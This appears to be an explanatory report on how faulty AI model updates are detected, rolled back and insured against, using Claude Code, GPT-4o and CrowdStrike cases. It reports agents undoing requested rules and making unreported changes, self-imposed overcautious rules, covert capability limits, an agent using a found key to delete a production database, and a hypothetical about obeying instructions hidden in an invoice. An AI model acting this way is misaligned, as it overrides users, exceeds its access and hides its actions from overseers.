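The model kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. It forgot things, repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

The display change hid this bug from staff, and an experiment with message handling that ran only inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and automated tests don't typically include a wait that long.

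Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, so the next request needed more computation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A sudden rise in the computation used by resumed sessions would probably have been easier to measure than a fall in the quality of the work.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make the newly released Opus 4.7 less wordy. It told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. The instruction had passed weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the 3% drop, which affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

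The last fault was the shortest-lived, but Anthropic ran those broader tests only because it was already investigating complaints about Claude Code. Without that investigation, the length limit could easily have stayed in place for much longer.

The overlap between the changes also slowed the search. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, about three weeks before the cache bug existed, so complaints caused by the bug were mixed in with earlier ones about something else. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's early response, which had implied that nothing was wrong.

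After the repairs, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated code reviewer again. The reviewer found the cache bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Better models may catch more such bugs before release. But the result is only mildly encouraging, because Anthropic already knew which changes to examine and which surrounding code the reviewer needed.

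### Weeks against 78 minutes

| Fault | Began | First complaints | Cause found | Repaired | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's content update | 19 July 2024, 04:09 UTC | Machines crashed almost at once | The bad update within 78 minutes, the underlying mismatch later | 05:27 UTC, for the update itself | 78 minutes |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Between late August and 4 September | 4 September; 18 September on Amazon's cloud | 30 to 44 days |
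| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | No separate date | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude: compiler error | 26 August 2025 | No separate date | By 4 September for Haiku 3.5, by 12 September for Opus 3 | 4 September; 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 to 17 days |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | Known from the start | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | No separate date | After more than a week of searching | 10 April | 15 days |
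| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | No separate date | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Even the length limit was live for about 70 times as long as CrowdStrike's bad file. When Anthropic had to search for the cause of a fault, most of the delay came before it found the cause. Developers recognise a fault sooner when its symptoms are obvious. For example, OpenAI recognised that the flattering version of GPT-4o was faulty in about three days.

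Seven faults are too few to give a typical figure, and they are not a fair sample. The table includes only faults that somebody found and for which the company published dates. It misses faults that customers put up with until the next model replaced the old one, so the true average could well be longer. It also misses most small faults that a provider catches within an hour, because these rarely get a postmortem, and including them would pull the average down.

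Most of the people who complained about Claude Code were watching it work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer can see a drop in quality and correct it, while in an automated process the drop stays "silent until 3 tasks downstream". The manufacturer's invoice agent is closer to the automated process because nobody reads its reasoning. The first complaint might come from a supplier who was paid the wrong amount.

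### Suspected changes that nobody can confirm

Users can also see a change where there was none. Suppose a thousand businesses each have an agent that gets 80% of invoices right, and each business checks ten invoices a day. On any given day, about 33 of them will find errors in at least five of their ten invoices by chance alone. If a few of those businesses write about it online, they may find one another and conclude that the provider has changed the model.

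This is why the provider also finds complaints hard to interpret. Feedback varies for no particular reason, as Anthropic said, but in August 2025 some of the people complaining had found a real fault.

In the forum post *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, one customer reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had suddenly changed. It now finished tasks almost instantly that used to take it some time, and the results were much poorer. Other users claimed to have seen signs in the technical data that a smaller model was answering. The customer was sure the behaviour had changed, but admitted having no way to check how OpenAI routed the requests. A smaller model, a lower effort setting or a bug could each make answers faster and worse, and these causes look much the same from outside.

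A provider's status page may not show whether the model is at fault either. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. In its first notice, OpenAI listed three parts of the API and said it was investigating "a potential issue". "Degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow responses, failed requests or bad answers, and OpenAI did not specify which in that notice. A customer whose agent had started making mistakes that morning would have had reason to suspect the model, but no confirmation.

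A larger dispute broke out in November 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5.2. On 24 November the developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that many Reddit users described the same experience, and that some thought Anthropic was protecting itself from competition. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said Claude had secretly undone the race and IQ filters his company had asked it to build.

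Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied to Schirano the next day that the company does not make answers about AI research worse while serving the model. During training, it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills to about the level of the older Opus 5.5. On 27 November, Arbus added that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Users could ask it to review and remove them.

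People had good reason to distrust this answer, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden limits on requests about developing leading AI models. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on 10 June that the company had dropped the secrecy. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Willison welcomed this but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limits altogether.

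So a hidden limit had existed five months earlier. But Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model, and the disclosure set off the protest. The June case shows that a provider may deliberately make some answers worse without telling the person who asked, but not that users can recognise this from the answers.

The evidence for the November claims was much weaker. It consisted of screenshots and second-hand stories, as Breunig (2026) notes in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. Nobody seemed to have published a complete record of a session or a repeatable experiment. A benchmark of AI development work did place Fable 5.2 below the Chinese model GLM-5.3, but the limit Anthropic had announced could explain that result.

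Several users offered Claude's admissions as proof. Breunig gives these no weight, because a model will nearly always apologise to an angry user, even for good work. Anyone can check this by pretending to be annoyed after the model has done a job well.

Breunig had run into similar trouble while doing experiments with Claude. After an offhand remark, Claude would change several settings before the next run without saying so, and Breunig then had to find the changes and repeat the run. Written instructions to change one thing at a time mostly solved the problem. GPT and GLM models also made unreported changes, as did models with their guardrails removed, which suggests that the cause was not a secret policy at Anthropic. Providers train models to make decisions without constantly asking, and an unannounced decision that the user dislikes looks like sabotage to the user.

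This explanation is more plausible than a hidden policy. One person's experience cannot rule the policy out, but a fair experiment could. Testers would give Fable 5.2 and other models a set of machine-learning jobs and a set of equally unfamiliar jobs from another field. They would run each job many times and have judges count the unrequested changes without knowing which model made them. If Fable 5.2 is sabotaging AI research, it should make more of these changes than the other models mainly in the machine-learning jobs, whereas overeager decision-making should show up in both sets.

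The distinction may matter less to Kozloski's company. If his description is accurate, the agent agreed to add a rule, removed it and did not report the removal. To the customer, that is a behavioural fault whatever caused it, although it isn't evidence of a bad update.

### How outsiders can test for a change

The most direct way to detect a behavioural fault is with a fixed test set. A customer saves some tasks with known answers, runs them through the service at regular intervals with the same settings, and tracks the score. The 300 old invoices that the manufacturer could keep for checking new models would also work as a test set.

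An early example shows how such a test can mislead. In 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, reported that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between its March and June versions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that couldn't recognise primes would still score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime".

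Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers to the test in a revised version, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The change was real in both cases, but the original test greatly exaggerated the loss of ability. The manufacturer's test set would have the same weakness if it contained no faulty invoices, since an agent that approved everything would get a perfect score.

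Another method compares the answers without marking them. *Model Equality Testing*, the 2024 study that found altered Llama models at 11 of 31 services, measures the distance between two collections of answers to the same prompt:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the original model, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the service under test, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. $E$ is the average over many pairs. If the two sources behave identically, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is zero.

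Suppose the answer is always "pay" or "hold", and $k$ is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. The original model answers "pay" 80% of the time and the service 60%. Two answers from the original match 68% of the time, two from the service 52%, and one from each 56%. The distance is $0.68 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08$. To check whether chance could produce this distance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and counts how often the distance between the groups is at least 0.08.

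With about ten answers per prompt, the 2024 test typically had a 77% chance of detecting the kinds of alteration its designers tried. It needs no answer key, but it cannot show whether a change made the model better or worse. Nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed model such as Claude, so a customer would have to compare new answers with the service's own earlier ones, and would miss any fault that was there from the beginning.

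*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor models regularly for about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Some APIs return the probability that the model gave to each possible token, which carries more information than the token alone. The method requests a single token many times and compares the average probabilities with earlier ones, and it could detect a change as small as one step of further training. It works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and many do not.

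Small or occasional changes are difficult to catch from a model's text alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how a customer could tell that a provider had substituted a cheaper model. Text-only tests worked poorly when the substitute was a compressed copy of the real model or handled only some requests. The misrouting of August 2025 resembled the second case, though it was unintentional. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, an outsider who sent a thousand test requests would have expected about eight to go to the wrong servers. Perhaps none would have, because sticky routing tended to keep each user on the same servers.

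A monitor on the API would also have missed all three faults of spring 2026, because the API was unaffected. To find them, a tester would have had to run Claude Code itself with its default settings and, for the cache bug, resume a session left idle for more than an hour.

Stella Laurenzo avoided this problem by auditing records of real work. According to InfoQ, she examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her method measures how the agent works as well as what it produces, so it can detect mistakes even when the agent recovers from them.

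Anthropic's explanation did not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms closely matched the three faults. Records of real work can also mislead, because the work changes as well as the model. A programmer who moves from planning a project to finishing it will probably need more edits and less research, even with the same model.

A successful workaround is less useful evidence. One Reddit user reported that the system prompt still contained the length limit Anthropic said it had removed, and wrote a script to counteract its effects by making the model check its sources before writing. InfoQ took the resulting improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but such a script might improve the output whether or not the limit was there.

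The manufacturer could combine two of these methods by running its saved invoices through its own agent every week and also counting how many tool calls each invoice takes and how often the agent asks for help. A weekly check with a 5% false alarm rate will produce two or three false alarms a year, so the manufacturer should repeat the test before blaming the provider. The combined methods would probably detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% within a week or two, but would be unlikely to detect a fall of three percentage points, which is about the size of the drop the length limit caused in Claude Code.

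## What a rollback repairs and what it leaves

Recovering from a bad update means stopping the spread, restoring the service and undoing the effects. CrowdStrike stopped the spread in 78 minutes, but restoring the service took about ten days because crashed machines often could not download the fix. Microsoft offered a tool that put the fix on a USB drive, but someone still had to take it to each machine.

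Once someone removed the bad file, the computer generally worked as before. Most of the lasting effects were outside the computers, such as missed flights and cancelled surgery.

Unlike CrowdStrike, the provider of a hosted AI model can stop a faulty update from spreading and restore the service in one step, by switching back to the old version. But switching back doesn't undo what agents have already done. If a manufacturer's invoice agent overpaid a supplier on Monday, restoring the old model on Tuesday would not recover the money.

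*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, separates an agent's "epistemic state", meaning its context and accumulated information, from the "world state", meaning the changes its actions have made to things outside it. A change to the world is reversible only if another action cancels it:

$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$$

Here $a$ is the original action, $a^{-1}$ is the action that cancels it, and "id" means that everything is as if neither had happened. A provider's rollback replaces the model but does not carry out any of these cancelling actions, and it normally leaves the agent's stored information unchanged.

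### How wrong actions add up

An invented example shows how much depends on the time before somebody notices. Suppose 5,000 agents use the same model and each takes 200 actions a day. A bad update makes an extra 0.5% of their actions wrong, and nobody can undo a tenth of the wrong ones. The number of wrong actions is

$$W = N \times a \times f \times T$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $a$ is how many actions each takes in a day, $f$ is the extra share that go wrong and $T$ is the number of days before the rollback. If the provider needs ten days to detect the fault and then rolls back at once, the agents take 50,000 wrong actions, and 5,000 of them are permanent. If it needs only 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did, the figures are about 270 and 27. Ten days is not a pessimistic assumption, since the six Claude faults of 2025 and 2026 lasted between four days and about six weeks.

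The assumption that a tenth of wrong actions are permanent is a guess and could be far too high or too low. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the ten-day fault would leave 400 permanent errors instead of 5,000. But Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic had limited knowledge of what customers' systems did with them. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where version histories make many mistakes easier to reverse.

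In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes of reversibility. They put 21.5% of the tools in the least reversible class, or 57% excluding tools that only read information. At 57%, the ten-day fault would leave about 28,000 permanent errors. That is probably too high for most businesses, because the study counts tools rather than how often agents use them. The labels are also drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, agreed with 75, and rated 67 of the other tools as harder to undo than their draft labels indicated.

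How much a fault matters to a particular business depends on which actions it affects. If an update makes an invoice agent misread amounts, most of the agent's wrong actions will be payments.

A business also has to find the wrong actions before it can reverse them. In the example, a business with one agent would have about ten extra wrong actions among the 2,000 its agent took in ten days. Checking all 2,000 at a minute each would take 33 hours, and the checker would also find the agent's ordinary mistakes.

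### What it takes to undo an action

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring things exactly.

1. Somebody has a full record of how things were before the action.
2. Whoever is responsible for the agent can put things back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

The manufacturer's overpayment meets only the condition about records. The manufacturer's books show the right amount, but it needs the supplier or the bank to return the money, and the supplier may have spent it. A refund would compensate the manufacturer without restoring exactly what it had before. The manufacturer might have missed another payment before the refund arrived because its account was short.

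Restoring a saved copy can also destroy good work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the later change too. Merging the versions kept the later change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Similarly, deleting a database table the agent had created could erase a row someone had added since, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

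The longer a fault lasts, the more correct work people build on its errors, and the harder each wrong action becomes to reverse. The formula for wrong actions therefore understates the harm from slow detection.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that automatically undo agents' actions. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS saves checkpoints and records its agents' actions so that an "Undo Agent" can reverse them if a measure of severity gets worse.

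Both systems need a sign that something has gone wrong, and an invoice agent that pays the wrong sum but reports success doesn't give one. SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the compensating actions, so a bad update to that model could make the repairs worse too.

### What remains after the old model returns

A coding agent's mistakes can become part of the customer's software. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked about 465,000 problems that AI coding tools had introduced into public projects. Of these, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, and the share was about the same for problems more than nine months old. Almost 90% of all the problems the study identified were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make software harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Some were more serious, such as an undefined variable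 that stayed in the code of a project called Firecrawl for 42 days.

The study shows that developers don't reliably fix problems introduced by an AI tool, even when they have months to do it, though it covers ordinary use rather than a bad update and doesn't include a comparison with code written by people. After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic reverted its changes and reset subscribers' usage limits. Neither step changed code that customers had already merged, and there is no public count of how much of that code was faulty.

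Messages are harder to take back because people have read them. Deleting Grok's May 2025 replies about South Africa, for example, could not erase them from users' memories or from news reports. There seems to be no public case of mistaken payments after a bad model update, so the manufacturer's overpayment is only a reasonable expectation.

Bad output can also enter other systems. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced this to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting, whose training had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. The setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

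OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the training data contained many examples with goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the setting, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

Wrong payment records could spread in a similar way. The manufacturer might use them to forecast next month's cash needs, and the forecast would stay wrong after the invoice agent was fixed.

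Many agents also save notes about finished jobs and consult them when they get a similar job. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers put errors into the memory of an agent called AgentDriver. The agent's performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks, although it added nothing new to its memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an error in one note affects later jobs and how the agent then writes it into new notes, so deleting the original note no longer removes the error.

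Suppose the faulty model saved a note that a supplier prints the amount due in the top right corner, when that is where the order number is. The restored model might read this note and make the same mistake. No published case seems to follow an agent's memory through a provider's rollback, so this too is a prediction. There is also little research on repairing memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the handling of agents' stored information.

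Customers may have rewritten their own prompts to cope with the fault. One Reddit user wrote a script to counteract Claude Code's length limit. A workaround like this could become useless or harmful after a rollback, but nobody appears to have measured how often that happens.

Anthropic's experience is only partial evidence that instructions written for one model can suit another poorly. The length limit, written for Opus 4.7, lowered that model's scores as much as those of the older Opus 4.6, so it may have been a bad instruction in general rather than a poor fit for the older model. Anthropic now tells its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the intended model, and customers could do the same.

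### Whether customers have a good version to return to

People who use a hosted model through the provider's own app usually can't go back to a known good version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. There was no transition period, and ChatGPT automatically moved old conversations to the closest GPT-5 model (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

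Many users were unhappy, and Sam Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying customers had it again. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman's admission that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work "was a mistake". Customers got the old version back only because enough of them complained and OpenAI agreed.

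Businesses that used the API never lost GPT-4o, so they could keep it while they tested GPT-5 or return to it if GPT-5 did worse. The objection is therefore wrong about API customers who pin a snapshot, as long as the snapshot is still available and the fault is in the new weights.

People may also disagree about which version is good. Some users missed GPT-4o's warmth, but OpenAI had said that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. For the manufacturer, a known good version is one that has already done well on its saved invoices. If it tests older models only after a fault appears, the testing will delay the rollback.

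A good version also doesn't stay available forever. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, and API customers could keep using it for the time being.

### When a provider cannot go back

A provider that has retired a model may still have the weights, but to bring it back it also needs enough computers to run it and serving software that still supports it. OpenAI was able to restore GPT-4o within days in August 2025, probably because it was still running the model for API customers.

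Computing capacity can limit who gets an old model back. When OpenAI restored other old models that month, it offered GPT-4.5 only to customers on its Pro plan because, Altman explained, "it costs a lot of GPUs". If a provider has moved most of its machines to a new model that needs fewer GPUs, it may not have enough capacity to return everyone to the old one at once. Even the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025, to a recent version of the same model, took around 24 hours.

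Sometimes the previous version also has the fault. OpenAI could not remove its models' habit of mentioning goblins by rolling back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4, or even to GPT-5.1. Returning to a model from before the habit began would have meant losing several generations of improvements. For a verbal quirk, it made more sense to suppress the word and fix the training data. The choice would be much harder if a dangerous fault had gone unnoticed through several releases.

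Rolling back might also restore a security flaw that the new version fixed. Suppose the old model sometimes followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in an invoice, while the new model ignores them but misreads amounts. Rolling back would correct the amounts but expose the manufacturer to the attack again. No provider seems to have reported a real case. CrowdStrike faced a mild form of the same trade-off, since the update it withdrew was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques.

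### Logs, approvals and delayed deletion

Customers can limit the damage without waiting for the provider by making their agents' actions easier to reverse. A deletion in April 2026 shows how much this can help and how it can fail.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the company's live database, causing a 30-hour outage. No report attributes the deletion to a model update, but the case is relevant because switching to an older model would not have restored the data.

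The database was on the hosting service Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side of the story in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a digital key on the user's computer. The key gave access to the whole account, and the agent used it to send a delete command through Railway's API. Anyone who deleted a database on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted it immediately. The command also made the backups appear to be gone.

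Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirmed that Railway recovered the data. Railway now also delays deletions through its API by 48 hours.

A delay before deletions become permanent helps only if somebody notices them in time. PocketOS could hardly miss the loss of its whole database, but an agent that deleted a few supplier records a day might go unnoticed for much longer. If nobody noticed for ten days, a 48-hour delay would save only the records deleted in the last two.

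Approval steps can stop a wrong action before it happens. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls it studied seemed to have a person involved in some way. But people rely less on these steps as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying some attention.

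Approval requests also take up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded jobs that involved no attack and found that their safeguard would have triggered an approval request at 1,904 of 8,761 steps (about 22%). A person who gets that many requests may start approving them without reading them. The manufacturer would probably do better to require approval only for payments and changes to suppliers' bank details.

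Logs help staff find wrong actions afterwards. If the provider publishes the dates of a fault, as Anthropic did, the manufacturer can list every payment its agent made in that period and compare each one with its invoice. The log should also record the instructions and notes the agent was using, so staff can remove any that the faulty model wrote.

In the example with 5,000 agents, suppose approval steps stopped 80% of the irreversible wrong actions. The ten-day fault would then leave 1,000 permanent errors instead of 5,000. Detecting the fault in two days instead of ten would have the same effect, and doing both would reduce the number to 200. Approval steps may also speed up detection, because an accountant who rejects several of the agent's payments in one morning is likely to suspect that something has changed.

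## Whether one bad update hits every dependent business together

Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance every year that a faulty AI agent costs them $1 million. An insurer that covers all of them would pay about $10 million a year on average. How much the total varies from year to year depends on whether the faults have separate causes.

If the losses are independent, about ten businesses have a loss in a typical year. The yearly total usually varies by about $3 million (one standard deviation). An insurer with $20 million in reserve would run short less than once in 500 years.

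Now suppose all the losses come from one bad update by a provider that every business uses. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and pays $1 billion in the other year. The expected total is still $10 million a year, but the standard deviation is about $99 million, and a $20 million reserve would cover only 2% of the claims in the year of the bad update.

For $n$ equal losses, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average loss is

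$$s^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)r\right]$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of one business's loss and $r$ is the correlation between any two businesses' losses. The correlation is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always happen together. As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches $r$, so the variance never falls below $r \times s^2$. Even a small correlation makes a large difference to the 1,000 businesses.

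| Correlation between two businesses' losses | Expected total | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $3 million |
| 0.01 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $32 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $99 million |

Insurers normally reduce this kind of uncertainty by insuring more customers. With 100,000 independent businesses, the standard deviation would be only about 3% of the expected total. If one update caused all the losses, the standard deviation would be about ten times the expected total, the same ratio as with 1,000 businesses.

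### A loss that more customers cannot average away

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result about the worst years. They write the harm from agent $k$ as

$$L_k = a_k M B + \xi_k$$

where $B$ is 1 if a shared shock happens and 0 if it doesn't, $M$ is the size of the shock, $a_k$ is the agent's exposure to it and $\xi_k$ is harm from the agent's own unrelated errors. The theorem has three main assumptions:

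- The exposures average 1 across a large group of agents.
- The unrelated errors are independent of the shock and of one another. They follow the same distribution, with mean $\mu$ and a finite variance.
- The shock's probability, $p$, is no greater than $1-\tau$, the fraction of cases that count as the worst.

As the number of agents grows, the average harm per agent in the worst cases approaches

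$$\frac{Mp}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

Suppose a bad update has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost each business $1 million, while unrelated errors cost each business $10,000 a year on average. The expected cost is $20,000 per business per year. Years with a bad update all fall within the worst 5% of years and make up a fifth of them, so the average cost in those worst years is $210,000 per business, whether the group has ten thousand businesses or a million. Without the shared update, a large group would pay about $10,000 per business in good and bad years alike.

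Nagaraj and Lee apply the theorem to a bad model update that ships to every agent at a time unrelated to how customers have set up their systems. CrowdStrike's update fits this description well, at least for machines that were online and had the faulty sensor version. An AI update fits it less well if it harms only some kinds of work. If only a tenth of the businesses were exposed, the same reasoning would give about $30,000 per business in the worst years instead of $210,000.

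The assumption that unrelated errors are independent could also fail, which would make things worse. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's theorems, every agent runs a different model and no shock is shared, but the agents respond to one another more strongly under stress. Adding more agents still can't average away all of the group's risk. For example, even if purchasing agents at several companies ran different models, each might see the others cancelling orders and cancel its own.

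### How insurers treat reliance on a few models

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies six conditions for insurability to AI, including that losses be independent of one another. It compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products or additions to policies, six older types of policy such as cyber and crime insurance, and six exclusions that remove AI losses from a policy. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the insurer publicly claimed to cover the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no position.

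Leung and colleagues conclude that most AI threats are familiar insurance problems in a new form. For example, a chatbot that invents a refund policy creates an ordinary liability claim against one company. They identify reliance on a few models as the clearest new problem, because one failure at a model provider can lead to claims from many policyholders at once.

Leung and colleagues relied on public material and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. They therefore treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound. Insurers may advertise more coverage than they would pay for after a bad update.

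Many policies don't mention AI. If an invoice agent overpaid a supplier, the manufacturer might claim under its crime, cyber or professional liability policy, and coverage would depend on wording written without AI agents in mind. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent coverage" as of March 2026. An insurer could have covered thousands of businesses against the same bad update without charging for that risk.

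Insurers had this problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the Lloyd's insurance market required insurers to state in their property policies, by 2020, whether cyber losses were covered or excluded. Insurers are now doing something similar for AI, partly by adding exclusions.

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers that explicitly cover AI agents limit their exposure to shared failures by excluding some, such as large outages at a model provider, and by capping each policy in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call these methods "blunt (but effective)" and recommend that insurers exclude losses from providers' failures for now.

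These exclusions protect the insurer by leaving the loss with its customers. The manufacturer could have insurance for its agent's isolated mistakes but none for a provider's bad update, the closest AI equivalent of the July 2024 outage. The manufacturer and insurer might also disagree about whether an exclusion applied. If the policy excluded only outages, the manufacturer could argue that there was no outage because the model kept running while it misread invoices. If the exclusion were broader, the insurer would need logs to prove that the provider had caused the loss. Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes of some of its own faults, so an insurer might struggle to trace one from outside the company.

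Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer coverage worth billions by 2030 if they pooled their data and modelled shared failures. They point out that insurers were rating the risk of nuclear accidents with "remarkable accuracy" by the 1970s, despite having little data, partly because they sent engineers to inspect the plants. That precedent is encouraging, but a nuclear plant changes much more slowly than an AI service, so an inspection of a model could be out of date within weeks. Trout also works for a company that develops a standard for insuring AI agents and would benefit if this market grew.

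Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents depends on the three main providers. They estimate it at over 80%, but an insurer can't use a market-wide figure to work out which of its own customers would fail together.

### Businesses that use the same model for different work

The example with 1,000 businesses exaggerates the danger because the update in it harms all of them equally. An update that makes a model worse at editing code might not affect a translation service. OpenAI's image bug of September 2026, for instance, affected only customers who sent pictures.

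Suppose the 1,000 businesses do ten different kinds of work, with 100 businesses in each. There are now ten possible harmful updates instead of one that harms everyone. Each has a 1% chance of happening and harms only the businesses doing one of the ten kinds of work. Every business still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so the expected total is still $10 million. But the standard deviation falls from $99 million to about $31 million, and the loss from any one update falls from $1 billion to $100 million.

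This is a large improvement, though the standard deviation is still ten times what it would be if the losses were independent. The improvement also depends on the insurer having a mix of customers. If an insurer specialised in software companies, most of its customers might use coding agents and have a bad month at the same time. Some faults would also affect several kinds of work at once. A model that became worse at following instructions would probably do worse at coding, invoices and customer service.

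Businesses that do the same work can also lose different amounts. Some will have pinned an older version of the model, and others will have limited what their agents can do without approval. Two manufacturers using the same invoice agent could have the same fault on the same day, and one could overpay a supplier by $50,000 while the other stops the payment.

Timing makes less difference to an insurer than to the businesses it covers. In July 2024, so many machines crashed at once that customers had to compete for technicians. One business might notice a behavioural fault in an AI model after two days and another after three weeks, which would spread out the work of fixing it. But if the insurer covers losses over a year, its total bill is the same whether the claims arrive on one morning or over a month.

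### Whether another provider would still be running

A business can reduce its dependence on one provider by keeping a second ready. How much this helps depends on whether the two fail separately. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, they will overlap for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, that rises to about nine and a half hours a year, more than ten times as long.

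Outages at a single provider are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all to fail at once, as they did on 3 September 2026. The companies later gave brief explanations, which Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected:

- OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. It installed a fix at about 8:17, but ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex later had another period of errors.
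- Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem, which ended by 9:16 a.m.
- SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

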